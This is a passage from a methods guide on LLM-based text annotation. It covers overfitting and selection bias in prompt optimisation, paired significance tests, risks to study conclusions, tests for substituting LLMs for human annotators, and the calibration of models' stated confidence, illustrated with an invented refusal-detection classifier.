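After two rounds of revision, the invented classifier labels 89% of its 200 development transcripts correctly. It will probably do worse on transcripts the team hasn't read, because the team wrote its rules to fit those 200, and the highest-scoring of several prompts tends to owe part of its score to chance. The held-out test set shows how much of the improvement carries over to new transcripts.

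### Rules fitted to particular cases

A rule written from a few errors will usually fix those errors, but it may not fix new ones. The invented team's rule about tool failures was based mostly on crashed commands. New transcripts will contain other failures, such as an expired password, and the model may not recognise them as tool failures. A rule can also cover cases it shouldn't. Cui and colleagues found that ERGO had learned from its errors that profanity alone is not hate speech, and its prompt then missed gendered slurs that GEPA's broader definition caught.

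Zhang and colleagues gave their optimisers only 20 training questions and measured gaps of up to 5.6 points between training and test scores. Only APE, which writes one batch of prompts and ranks them without revising them, showed no gap. This suggests that repeated revision caused much of the gap in the other methods.

### Luck in choosing the best prompt

The other cause is selection. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that it arises whenever someone compares alternatives on one labelled set and reports the best score, even if no model is trained.

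Suppose five prompts are all 85% accurate, and a team scores each on 100 validation examples. Each score has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 points. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The winning prompt will therefore score about 89% on average, 4 points above its true accuracy, although it is no better than the other four.

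In practice all five prompts label the same 100 examples, so their errors are not independent. An easy sample raises all the scores together and gives no prompt an advantage. If ρ is the correlation between the scores, σ their standard error and κₖ the expected maximum of *k* standard normal draws, then

$$\text{average overstatement} \approx \kappa_k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Suppose any two of the prompts disagree on 10 examples, with one right and the other wrong on each. Then ρ is 1 − 0.10 / (2 × 0.85 × 0.15), or about 0.61, and the overstatement falls from about 4 points to 2.6. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a more general version that allows some prompts to be truly better than others. They also warn against a common shortcut for κₖ, √(2 ln *k*), which gives 1.67 for four prompts instead of the correct 1.03.

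Measured gaps are often larger than in this example, because optimisers use fewer examples and compare more prompts. Cui and colleagues found that DSPy's scores on batches of 35 examples were up to 14 points above test accuracy. At 85% accuracy, a score on 35 examples has a standard error of about 6 points, so luck can produce a 14-point gap when an optimiser compares many prompts.

Hu and Tang had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and used the same set of examples in every round to choose among them. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and checked the final prompts on 600 held-out examples. When the set had 16 examples, the final prompts scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on the held-out examples, depending on the task and model. When it had 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

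They found the same problem in GEPA's validation scores when it had only 16 validation examples:

| Task | Gain on 16 validation examples | Gain on 600 held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| TREC, type of question | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77, customer's intent | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GSM8K, arithmetic problems | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 validation examples, the two gains differed by at most 3 points.

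A team can estimate how large a gain luck alone would produce. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* for SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a document of instructions. SkillOpt made 20 comparisons on 50 maths problems. In a simulation where no version was better than the original, the best of 20 still appeared to gain 6.2 points in the median run. SkillOpt's reported gain was 6.0 points, and it shrank to 0.4 on new problems. Other gains in the study were real. For example, GEPA raised one model's accuracy on held-out maths problems from 82.8% to 90.4%.

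Choosing by validation score is still worthwhile. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), prompts chosen on small samples kept a median advantage of 1.7 points over the average candidate on new examples. But it is a mistake to report the winning score as the prompt's accuracy. Small validation sets can also miss real differences between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right but were 8.3 points apart on 120 held-out examples.

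### The invented classifier on held-out transcripts

The invented team freezes its prompt and runs it once on the held-out test set, which has 100 refusals and 300 other transcripts. The classifier produces 80 true positives, 20 false negatives, 36 false positives and 264 true negatives.

| Invented results | Development set, after round 2 | Held-out test set |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 43/50 = 86% | 80/100 = 80% |
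| False-positive rate | 15/150 = 10% | 36/300 = 12% |
| Precision | 43/58 = 74% | 80/116 = 69% |
| Accuracy | 178/200 = 89% | 344/400 = 86% |

Every figure is worse, but not by more than chance could explain. The standard error of a difference between two independent proportions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

The standard error of the difference in recall is √(0.86 × 0.14 / 50 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 100), or 6.3 points, so the fall of 6 points is slightly less than one standard error. For the false-positive rate, the standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 150 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 300), or 3.1 points, and the rise is 2 points. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if it is at least about two standard errors.

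This doesn't show that the prompt is free of overfitting. The data are compatible with anything from a fall in recall of about 18 points to a rise of about 6. The two sets may also differ in their mix of easy and hard cases, since the team could fill its development set with keyword hits and disputed transcripts. The team should publish the held-out figures with their uncertainty. The Wilson intervals are 71% to 87% for recall and 9% to 16% for the false-positive rate.

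### Comparing two prompts on the same transcripts

The held-out score doesn't show whether the revision helped, because the first prompt might also have reached 80% recall on these transcripts. To find out, the team has to run both prompts on the test set and compare them transcript by transcript. Suppose the first prompt catches 70 of the 100 refusals:

| Invented results for 100 refusals | Revised prompt catches it | Revised prompt misses it |
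|---|---|---|
| **First prompt catches it** | 66 | 4 |
| **First prompt misses it** | 14 | 16 |

The 66 refusals that both prompts catch and the 16 that both miss reveal nothing about which prompt is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 18. If the prompts were equally good, each of these would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. With *b* refusals gained and *c* lost, the two-sided *p*-value is

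$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

with a maximum of 1. For 14 gained and 4 lost, *p* is about 0.03, which is fairly good evidence of improvement. A comparison that ignored the pairing and treated 70% and 80% as results from separate samples would give a *p*-value of about 0.10. Pairing helps because it removes the variation that comes from some transcripts being harder than others.

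The same net gain can be much weaker evidence. If the revised prompt had gained 25 refusals and lost 15, recall would again have risen from 70% to 80%, but *p* would be about 0.15. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, for example, optimised a prompt that asks whether a statement is hearsay under American law. Accuracy on 25 validation examples rose from 76% to 96%, but on 49 test examples the number of right answers rose only from 35 to 36, because the new prompt corrected seven answers and got six wrong that had been right.

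McNemar's test assumes that the team chose both prompts before looking at these labels. Hu and Tang note that its error rate no longer holds if someone picks the best of several prompts on the same examples and then tests it. The test is also a poor rule for accepting each edit during revision. On TREC, loops that required a significant result before accepting a rewrite finished 7 to 12 points below loops that accepted any higher score, because small sets rarely produce significant results.

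Even a fair comparison needs enough examples. Hu and Tang scored the first and last prompts of each loop on 64 examples that the loop had not used. This removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still typically off by about 6 points. They estimate that detecting a gain of a few points takes a few hundred examples.

### How the choice of model and prompt can change a study's conclusions

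Most teams want labels to answer another question, such as whether one agent refuses more often than another, and a classifier with good test scores can still lead them to the wrong answer. Suppose agents A and B each refuse in 5% of 1,000 transcripts, and the classifier has 80% recall for both. Its false-positive rate is 12% for agent A, whose tools often crash, and 6% for agent B. It will flag about 15% of A's transcripts and 10% of B's, and a standard test will find this difference highly significant even though the agents refuse equally often.

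In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion. They call this "LLM hacking", whether or not the researcher intended it. They took 37 annotation tasks from 21 social-science datasets and labelled the texts with 18 models, using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "this label is more common in group A than in group B", once with the human labels and once with each set of LLM labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong when the LLM result differed from the human one.

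| Model | Finds an effect where human labels show none | Misses an effect | Reverses an effect | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without an effect in the human labels. The models compared were the best and worst of the 18. Even when a model's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated effect size was off by 41% to 77% on average.

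A dishonest researcher could do much more damage by choosing the model and prompt that give the desired result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. Where there was a real effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. These figures show what someone could get away with when choosing from around 100 combinations, not how often careful researchers go wrong. Even when Baumann and colleagues kept only the seven best models, a researcher could still invent or hide an effect about 70% of the time.

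The error rates depend on a strict definition, under which a *p*-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a wrong conclusion. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold. Baumann and colleagues created about half of the hypotheses themselves, by splitting texts on keywords. All 18 models are now old, and stronger models in the study did better, so current ones probably have lower error rates. However, the gains from model size were shrinking, and in one task a classifier with an F1 of 0.96 still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. More detailed prompts or added examples made very little difference to the error rates once accuracy was taken into account.

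The most effective remedy researchers tested was collecting more human labels. When they used only 100 randomly chosen texts labelled by people, they found false effects about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human labels with uncorrected LLM labels. However, a sample of 100 misses many real effects, and even with 1,000 human labels the overall risk of error was about 20%. Statistical corrections for the LLM's errors also reduced false effects, but could greatly increase the number of real effects missed.

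Baumann and colleagues also recommend choosing the model, prompt and analysis before seeing any results, and reporting the conclusion from every combination tried. The hypothetical team could compare its two agents using each of the three prompts that did best in validation. If the agents differ under only one prompt, the team shouldn't rely on that difference.

### Whether the model can replace a human annotator

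Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a test for deciding whether an LLM can stand in for a human annotator. It needs no gold labels, but at least three people have to label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen texts. The test, known as the alt-test, works like this:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each text, check whether the LLM or that person agrees with more of the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
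2. Calculate the share of texts on which the LLM did at least as well as the person, ρ_LLM, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the LLM, ρ_human.
3. Test whether ρ_LLM is significantly greater than ρ_human − ε. The margin ε is an allowance for the LLM's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
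4. Repeat this for each annotator, and correct for having run several tests. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

The choice of margin, ε, can decide the result. Suppose the LLM does better than the first annotator on 6 of 100 transcripts, worse on 10 and equally well on 84. Then ρ_LLM is 0.90 and ρ_human is 0.94, a difference of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.04. If ε is 0.2, the difference is four standard errors below the margin and the LLM wins easily. If ε is 0.1, the difference is only 1.5 standard errors below it, and the LLM doesn't win.

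Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompting, but none passed on the two hardest when given instructions alone. Within one dataset of skin images, all the models they could test passed on questions about colour but had trouble with shape.

The basic test works poorly for classifiers of rare categories. Suppose three annotators agree completely on 100 transcripts, 5 of which are refusals. A program that always answers "no refusal" matches them on 95. Its agreement with the annotators is only 0.05 lower than their agreement with each other, so it passes even with ε at 0.1. Calderon and colleagues describe an adjustment for unbalanced labels, which the invented team would need.

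*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that handles this case better and doesn't need the same people to label every text. The test repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each text, replaces one of them with the LLM's label, and compares agreement before and after, usually by Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the LLM passes if the replacement increases disagreement by significantly less than 10%. In the example above, the program that never flags anything would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.48 and fail.

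Omar and colleagues found that about 100 texts are often enough. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each model used its best prompting technique. If they chose the best technique by its results on the same texts, some of that increase is luck.

An LLM that passes either test agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, but a study based on its labels can still reach the wrong conclusion. Baumann and colleagues found this with models that passed the alt-test. Agreement among the human annotators didn't predict the risk of a wrong conclusion either.

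### When to test again

**After a model update.** The held-out results apply only to the prompt and model version tested. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study of toxicity classifiers in which updates to hosted models worsened 10.9% of individual predictions. In 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved, some previously correct labels became wrong. The benefit of optimising a prompt can also change with the model. On a feedback task that Zhang and colleagues used, one of six methods beat the plain prompt with Claude Haiku 4.5, but four did with Amazon Nova Lite. After an update, the team should rerun the frozen prompt on the whole test set and compare the old and new labels with McNemar's test.

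*TextReg* (2026) describes how optimised prompts collect narrow instructions that fit particular samples. Such a prompt can keep its score on held-out examples from the same source but do worse on related material. If the invented team starts collecting transcripts from another agent, it needs a new labelled sample from that agent, because even a carefully separated test set from the old one can't reveal this problem.

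Rerunning a frozen prompt on the test set to monitor a model does no harm by itself, but a team that tries five prompts on it and publishes the best result has used it as a validation set. At 80% recall on 100 refusals, the standard error is 4 points, so the best of five equally good prompts would look up to about 5 points better than it is. Revising the prompt after reading its test errors is worse. When Mitra and Mahmud deliberately showed test examples to their optimiser, accuracy on those examples was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld them. A team that has revised its prompt in response to test errors should move those transcripts to the development set and label new ones for testing. Setting aside a second test set at the start is easier.

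### What to record

Other people can check the result only if the team keeps a record of how it got there. Baumann and colleagues ask for every model, prompt and setting tried, including the rejected ones, and for the rule that decided between them. For the invented classifier, the record should contain:

- the exact prompt, the dated version of the model, its settings and the date of the run, since a general model name can later refer to a different version;
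- the version of the codebook, and how the team sampled and divided its transcripts;
- the validation score of every candidate prompt, and the number of times anyone scored a prompt on the test set;
- the gold label and the classifier's label for each test transcript, so that others can recalculate the figures and run paired tests;
- any requests that failed or that the model's provider blocked, and how the team counted them.

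Leaving out test items because the provider blocked the request could change the measured recall considerably, since transcripts about hacking are more likely than most both to be blocked and to contain a refusal. Mitra and Mahmud had to leave out 2 of 40 test items on one task for this reason. If the transcripts are private, the team can still publish an identifier and both labels for each one.

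## Asking the model how confident it is

On the held-out test set, the invented classifier labels 86% of transcripts correctly, so about one label in seven is wrong, and the labels don't show which. The team can't reread every transcript, but it can ask the model for a confidence score with each label, then have people check the labels with low scores. This method requires no training and works with any model, but it saves effort only if wrong labels tend to get lower scores than right ones.

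### Where the number comes from

Researchers call such a score self-reported, stated or verbalised confidence. The request can be simple. For example, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tells the model to add a whole number from 0 to 100 to its answer, and explains that 100 means complete certainty and 50 a coin flip.

The model generates this number as text, just as it generates the label. If *x* is the prompt with the transcript and *ŷ* is the label the model has just written, it draws the score *c* from

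$$c \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, \hat{y})$$

which is the distribution it has learned for text that follows a label and a request for confidence. No step in the generation checks how often labels with that score are right, which is what probability calibration depends on. The model hasn't seen the team's gold labels, and it has no record of how often its earlier labels were right. When it writes "95%", that shows only that "95" was a likely thing to write at that point.

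Models learn from human writing, and people tend to round their estimates, so models' confidence scores are likely to be round too. On a task about life expectancy, Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the scores from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Developers then train the model to follow instructions, which seems to make its confidence less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after this training. On average, the training raised accuracy by 3.7% and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1%. One possible reason, Michael and colleagues suggest, is that the model learns to state more confidence if the people who rate answers during training prefer confident ones.

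Developers can also train the score directly. One method rewards the model with

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model loses reward when its score is far from the outcome. When Wang and colleagues used this reward on the small model Qwen3-8B, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. The model almost always wrote high scores, so training rarely tried a low one and had little chance to reinforce it. On a harder set of maths problems, accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues got better results by first training the model on examples with a wide range of scores. A team that uses a hosted model usually can't do this and has to take the scores as they come.

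### From early promise to current results

The case for asking the model goes back to *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), in which Katherine Tian and colleagues requested a best guess and the probability that it was correct. According to Cacioli's summary in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), they found that in models trained on human ratings, stated confidence could be better calibrated than the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, but simple requests still produced overconfident scores. The finding about calibration was useful because many companies don't give users the assigned probabilities.

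A year later, Miao Xiong and colleagues tested a wider range of methods in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* They found that stated confidence was often too high, although it tended to improve in more capable models. They also found that agreement among several sampled answers was a better guide to correctness than the stated number.

Michael and colleagues ran a more recent test, preregistering their analysis before they collected results. They gave 11 models six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but got 79% of the answers right. They were most overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, but nearly all of them were underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension, where they did very well.

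The life expectancy task shows this most clearly, because its difficulty varies while everything else stays the same. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within a given number of years. Official life tables supply the true probability.

| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
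| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Stated confidence fell as the task got harder, but not by enough. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have long observed it in people. A team therefore can't correct stated confidence by subtracting a fixed amount, since the model may be underconfident on an easier batch of transcripts. Reasoning models were much better calibrated on this task, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for chat models.

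Models differ widely on ConfidenceBench, a test built by ffrench-Constant and colleagues. Its 200 multiple-choice questions cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts unavailable to a model, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Brier scores for 15 models ranged from 0.103 to 0.367. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse.

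A stricter comparison is with a model that gives its overall accuracy *a* as its confidence in every answer. It would score *a*(1 − *a*) by the formula given earlier. The last column below shows this score for some of the models and for the one person who took the test.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it had stated its accuracy every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
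| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The confidence scores from Claude Opus 4.6 were much better than giving every answer the same well-chosen score, so they helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. The scores from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were worse than that constant. They were either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, with little relation to whether the answer was right.

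Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the newest may do better. But Flash-Lite came last even though it was one of the most recent models in the test. Within each generation, the larger model had the lower (better) Brier score. Teams often choose small, cheap models like Flash-Lite to label thousands of texts, and good results from a company's largest model don't guarantee good results from its smaller ones.

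### Why labels may differ from answers

Both of these tests use questions and estimates rather than categories. Uncertainty about a question usually comes from a missing fact or a difficult calculation. A classifier has the whole text, and its uncertainty often comes from unclear category boundaries. For example, when an agent leaves one step of a security test for a human, the model may interpret everything that happened correctly but lack the information to decide whether this team calls it a refusal.

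This makes "90% confident" ambiguous. It could mean a 90% chance that a careful person would call the transcript a refusal in the ordinary sense, that the label follows the codebook, or that it matches the label these annotators settled on. ECE and AUROC use only the last. If three of five annotators call the transcript a refusal, 60% would be a sensible score, but any single gold label makes the answer either right or wrong. The model can also be confidently wrong when it lacks information about a labeling convention, as with the dataset where companies count as "human beings". ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a study which found that uncertainty estimates can get worse when questions have several valid answers.

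Direct evidence on classification is more limited. The most useful comes from Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. They tested Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four tasks: two on the sentiment of film reviews, one on the topic of questions, and one on whether a product matches a search. The average AUROC of stated confidence was 0.66 for Qwen and 0.69 for Claude, so a right label had a better than even chance of outscoring a wrong one, but many wrong labels still had high confidence. Average ECE was 0.235 for Qwen and 0.184 for Claude.

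In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small open models and found that the calibration of their stated confidence depended heavily on the task. On a hard set of ten-option questions, five models got between 16% and 29% right but stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. The models did not fail consistently in this way when classifying sentiment, news topics or whether one sentence implies another. Stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than the probabilities of the label tokens and sometimes worse.

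Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, studied a classification task that resembles the refusal problem more closely, because the correct label depends on a narrow definition. They asked 12 open models whether one thing directly causes another. For example, exposure to a virus leads to a positive test only through infection, so the right answer is "no". The models wrongly answered "yes" for 40.0% of such indirect links, compared with 28.2% of pairs with neither an indirect nor a reversed link. They gave a confidence of at least 80% for 80.8% of these false positives.

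A reviewer who checked only the answers below 80% would therefore have missed about four in five of the errors on indirect links. In the invented example, a transcript where a command crashes and the agent says it is "unable" to continue could mislead a model in the same way, because it looks like a refusal and the rule that excludes it is easy to miss. If the model doesn't take the rule into account when it chooses the label, the rule won't lower its confidence either.

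### A handful of distinct values

Even when low scores point to errors, a model may give too few different scores for a useful cut-off. Merdjanovska and colleagues show this with Qwen3-32B on SST-2, a set of 872 film review sentences to label as positive or negative. The model used only eight values on the whole set: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98%. More than half of its scores were exactly 95%.

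Suppose a team wants the labels it keeps to be at least 98% accurate and sends the rest to people. If it rejects the 23.6% of labels with the lowest scores, the remainder are 97.9% accurate. Labels with the same score have to be kept or rejected together, so the next possible cut-off rejects 39.7%. People would have to read about 140 more sentences to make up the missing 0.1 percentage points.

Scores clustered on a few values elsewhere too. Qwen used between 8 and 12 distinct values on each of the four tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the five most common values covered 96% of the scores. Letting the models reason first made little difference, and they used even fewer values on a scale from 0 to 9.

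Bunched scores can also distort comparisons between methods. Researchers often plot accuracy against the share of labels rejected and measure the area under the curve, known as AUARC. Joining the points with straight lines gives a method credit for cut-offs that its scores don't allow, so Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend a stepped line instead. The change matters most for a method that runs the same prompt four times and uses the share of matching labels as its confidence. On Qwen, its AUARC fell from 0.808 with straight lines to 0.683 with steps, which moved it from first to last among five methods.

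Their remedy uses information that the written number discards. When the model writes "95", it has assigned a probability to every digit that could have stood in each place. Merdjanovska and colleagues replace the written number with the average over all ten digits in each position:

$$\text{confidence} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10\,d \cdot P(\text{tens digit}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units digit}=d)$$

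In an invented example, the tens digit for one transcript is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The tens place contributes 10 × (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 8) = 87 and the units place 0.8 × 5 = 4, for a score of 91%. If the model put nearly all its probability on 9 and 5 for another transcript, that score would be close to 95%, whereas reading only the most likely digits would give 95% for both transcripts.

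The formula is an approximation because the probability of each units digit depends on the tens digit. Commercial APIs return probabilities only for the text the model wrote, so if it wrote a score in the 90s, they give the probability of each units digit after a 9 but not after an 8. The error is probably small, since the tens digit affects the result much more than the units digit does.

| Qwen3-32B | Written number | Weighted by digit probability |
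|---|---|---|
| Distinct values on SST-2 | 8 | 630 |
| Share rejected to reach 98% accuracy on SST-2 | 39.7% | 28.1% |
| AUARC, average of four tasks | 0.713 | 0.736 |
| AUROC, average of four tasks | 0.661 | 0.670 |
| ECE, average of four tasks | 0.235 | 0.234 |

The finer scale gives the team many more cut-offs to choose from at no extra cost. It barely improves calibration, and it ranks right labels above wrong ones only slightly better than before.

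The remedy also requires token probabilities, which many interfaces don't provide. Without them, a team can ask the model for its two most likely labels and a probability for each. This lowered ECE from 0.235 to 0.202 for Qwen and from 0.184 to 0.131 for Claude, perhaps because the model had to write down an alternative. The scores still bunched just as much.

### What the model represents internally

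Stated confidence might be poor because the model has no information about its own errors, or because that information doesn't affect the number it writes. Researchers can investigate this in open models by reading the activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. They fit a probe, a weighted sum of the activations that predicts some quantity. If a simple probe predicts well on new examples, the activations contain information about that quantity.

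Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted two probes to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. On new questions, in the model the paper reports in most detail, the first probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and the second explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

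They then compared the weights of the two probes using their cosine, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer of the model, so the information that predicts a correct answer is largely separate from the information that determines the confidence the model states.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are close to perpendicular, so a cosine near zero means the directions are unrelated rather than opposed. Miao and Ungar also compared groups of ten directions for each quantity, and the groups were nearly as far apart as random groups.

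The way they asked also mattered. When the model only rated its confidence and did not solve the problem, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy agreed weakly, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it did both in one response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so activations linked to high confidence tended to go with wrong answers. Miao and Ungar think the effort of solving a hard problem looks, inside the model, like a sign of confidence. That is still a hypothesis. A classifier prompt usually requests the label and the score together, so a team could try a separate request for the score and see whether AUROC improves. (The order of the two within one response also matters, and the next section covers it.)

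Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to correct the scores. For each question, they adjusted the activations until the model stated roughly the confidence the probe predicted. On maths problems, this cut ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in one model, from 0.351 to 0.033 in another, and from 0.360 to 0.107 in the third.

Cacioli found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B, an even smaller model. On trivia questions, it stated nearly the highest possible confidence 97.7% of the time, and its scores had an AUROC of 0.554. A probe of its activations reached 0.805. Cacioli then tried to train the model to give scores that reflected how likely it was to be right. The preregistered attempt lowered AUROC to 0.509 because almost all the training examples had high confidence. An unplanned second attempt added questions the model usually got wrong and raised AUROC to 0.774, but the trained model gave only two scores,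 5% and 95%, and its accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 points.

These results come from small models and questions with checkable answers. The best models in ConfidenceBench stated scores that clearly tracked accuracy, so the separation may be weaker in large models. Any probe of a classifier's activations may detect that a transcript is hard to read or borderline, but it can't detect a decision that the team made privately and left out of the prompt.

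### How wording changes the score

If a score measured the chance that a label is right, rephrasing the request would not change it. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues tested this on nine models in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026). They kept each answer fixed and asked for confidence in seven ways: on scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 100% and 0 to 10; with the word "probability", "certainty" or "confidence"; and with phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", either written out or as lettered options. They then converted all the responses to the same scale.

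GPT-4o's stated confidence in one answer, to a question about a children's television series, ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 depending on the wording. This was an extreme case chosen as an illustration, but on average stated confidence still varied more with wording than any of the four other confidence measures tested. It varied less in larger models.

Xia and colleagues also checked whether the confidence score changed when the answer did. When asked for the genre of *Amen*, a situation comedy, the model Mistral gave several answers, including drama and reggae, each with a confidence score between 85% and 95%. Scores like these may reflect how familiar a question looks, and they are of little use for judging a particular answer.

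In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five open models an answer to a question and had them write only the probability that it was correct. On average, the models gave a correct answer 5.6 percentage points more confidence than a plausible wrong one. In 46% of pairs the two answers got the same score, and in 22% the wrong answer got the higher score. The models did give low confidence to absurd answers, such as the answer to a different question, which got about 18% on average.

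Spelling affected the models' confidence more than correctness did. When a trivia question had several accepted forms of the right answer, the models gave the standard form 11.4 points more confidence than the first alternative in the dataset's list. They also gave their own wrong answers slightly more confidence than another model's wrong answers to the same question, even though Kim and Kang didn't tell them which model had written each answer.

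A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so alternative spellings don't arise within a run. But the finding suggests that a model's scores could shift if a team renamed its label from "refusal" to "declined step", even if it classified every item the same way. The finding also matters when one model checks another's labels and states its confidence in them, which is a common design. If the checking model can barely tell right answers from plausible wrong ones, its scores won't help find many errors. Kim and Kang's main experiment is on token probabilities, which also depend heavily on the text before the answer.

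Karmakar and Chatterjee varied the wording of the task itself, with five versions of each prompt, and asked for confidence in a follow-up message. After one paraphrase, Mistral-7B gave a confidence score that a program could read only 0.2% of the time on SST-2 and 0.6% on news topics, compared with more than 80% for most of the other versions. Average figures would hide this failure. A team that dropped the unreadable responses would be measuring calibration on a tiny and probably unusual part of its data.

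On the hard ten-option questions, all five models remained overconfident when Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. Wording affects the size of the confidence score more than the general tendency to be overconfident on hard tasks.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested several ways of wording the request for a confidence score, using questions about medical images and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped little or not at all, and most other wordings were no better than a plain request. Asking for several candidate answers with a probability for each did improve the scores, and the same approach lowered ECE in the classification tests.

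### What refining the prompt does to the scores

The two meanings of calibration meet when a team refines its prompt and then looks at its confidence scores. If the model in the invented example writes "95%" beside every label, whatever the prompt says, the two rounds of revision bring its accuracy closer to that number:

| Invented results, 95% on every label | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
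|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt, development set | 77.5% | 0.175 | 0.205 | 0.50 |
| After round 1, development set | 85.5% | 0.095 | 0.133 | 0.50 |
| After round 2, development set | 89% | 0.06 | 0.102 | 0.50 |
| After round 2, held-out test set | 86% | 0.09 | 0.128 | 0.50 |

On the development set, ECE has fallen by about two thirds and the Brier score has halved, but the confidence scores still don't help find the 22 remaining errors.

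Any overfitting in the accuracy also affects ECE. On the held-out transcripts, ECE is 0.09 rather than 0.06 because the prompt does worse there. If further work raised accuracy to 99%, ECE would fall to zero and then rise to 0.04 as the model became underconfident.

When the scores vary, refinement can make them worse. Take the earlier version of the invented model that writes "95%" on half its labels and "60%" on the other half, and is right exactly that often. New rules often settle exactly the cases that a model found unclear. Suppose that they correct 23 of the 40 errors in the "60%" group and none in the "95%" group, and that the model keeps writing the same scores:

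| Invented results, scores of 95% and 60% | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 77.5% | 0 | 0.144 | 0.75 |
| After refinement | 89% | 0.115 | 0.121 | 0.65 |

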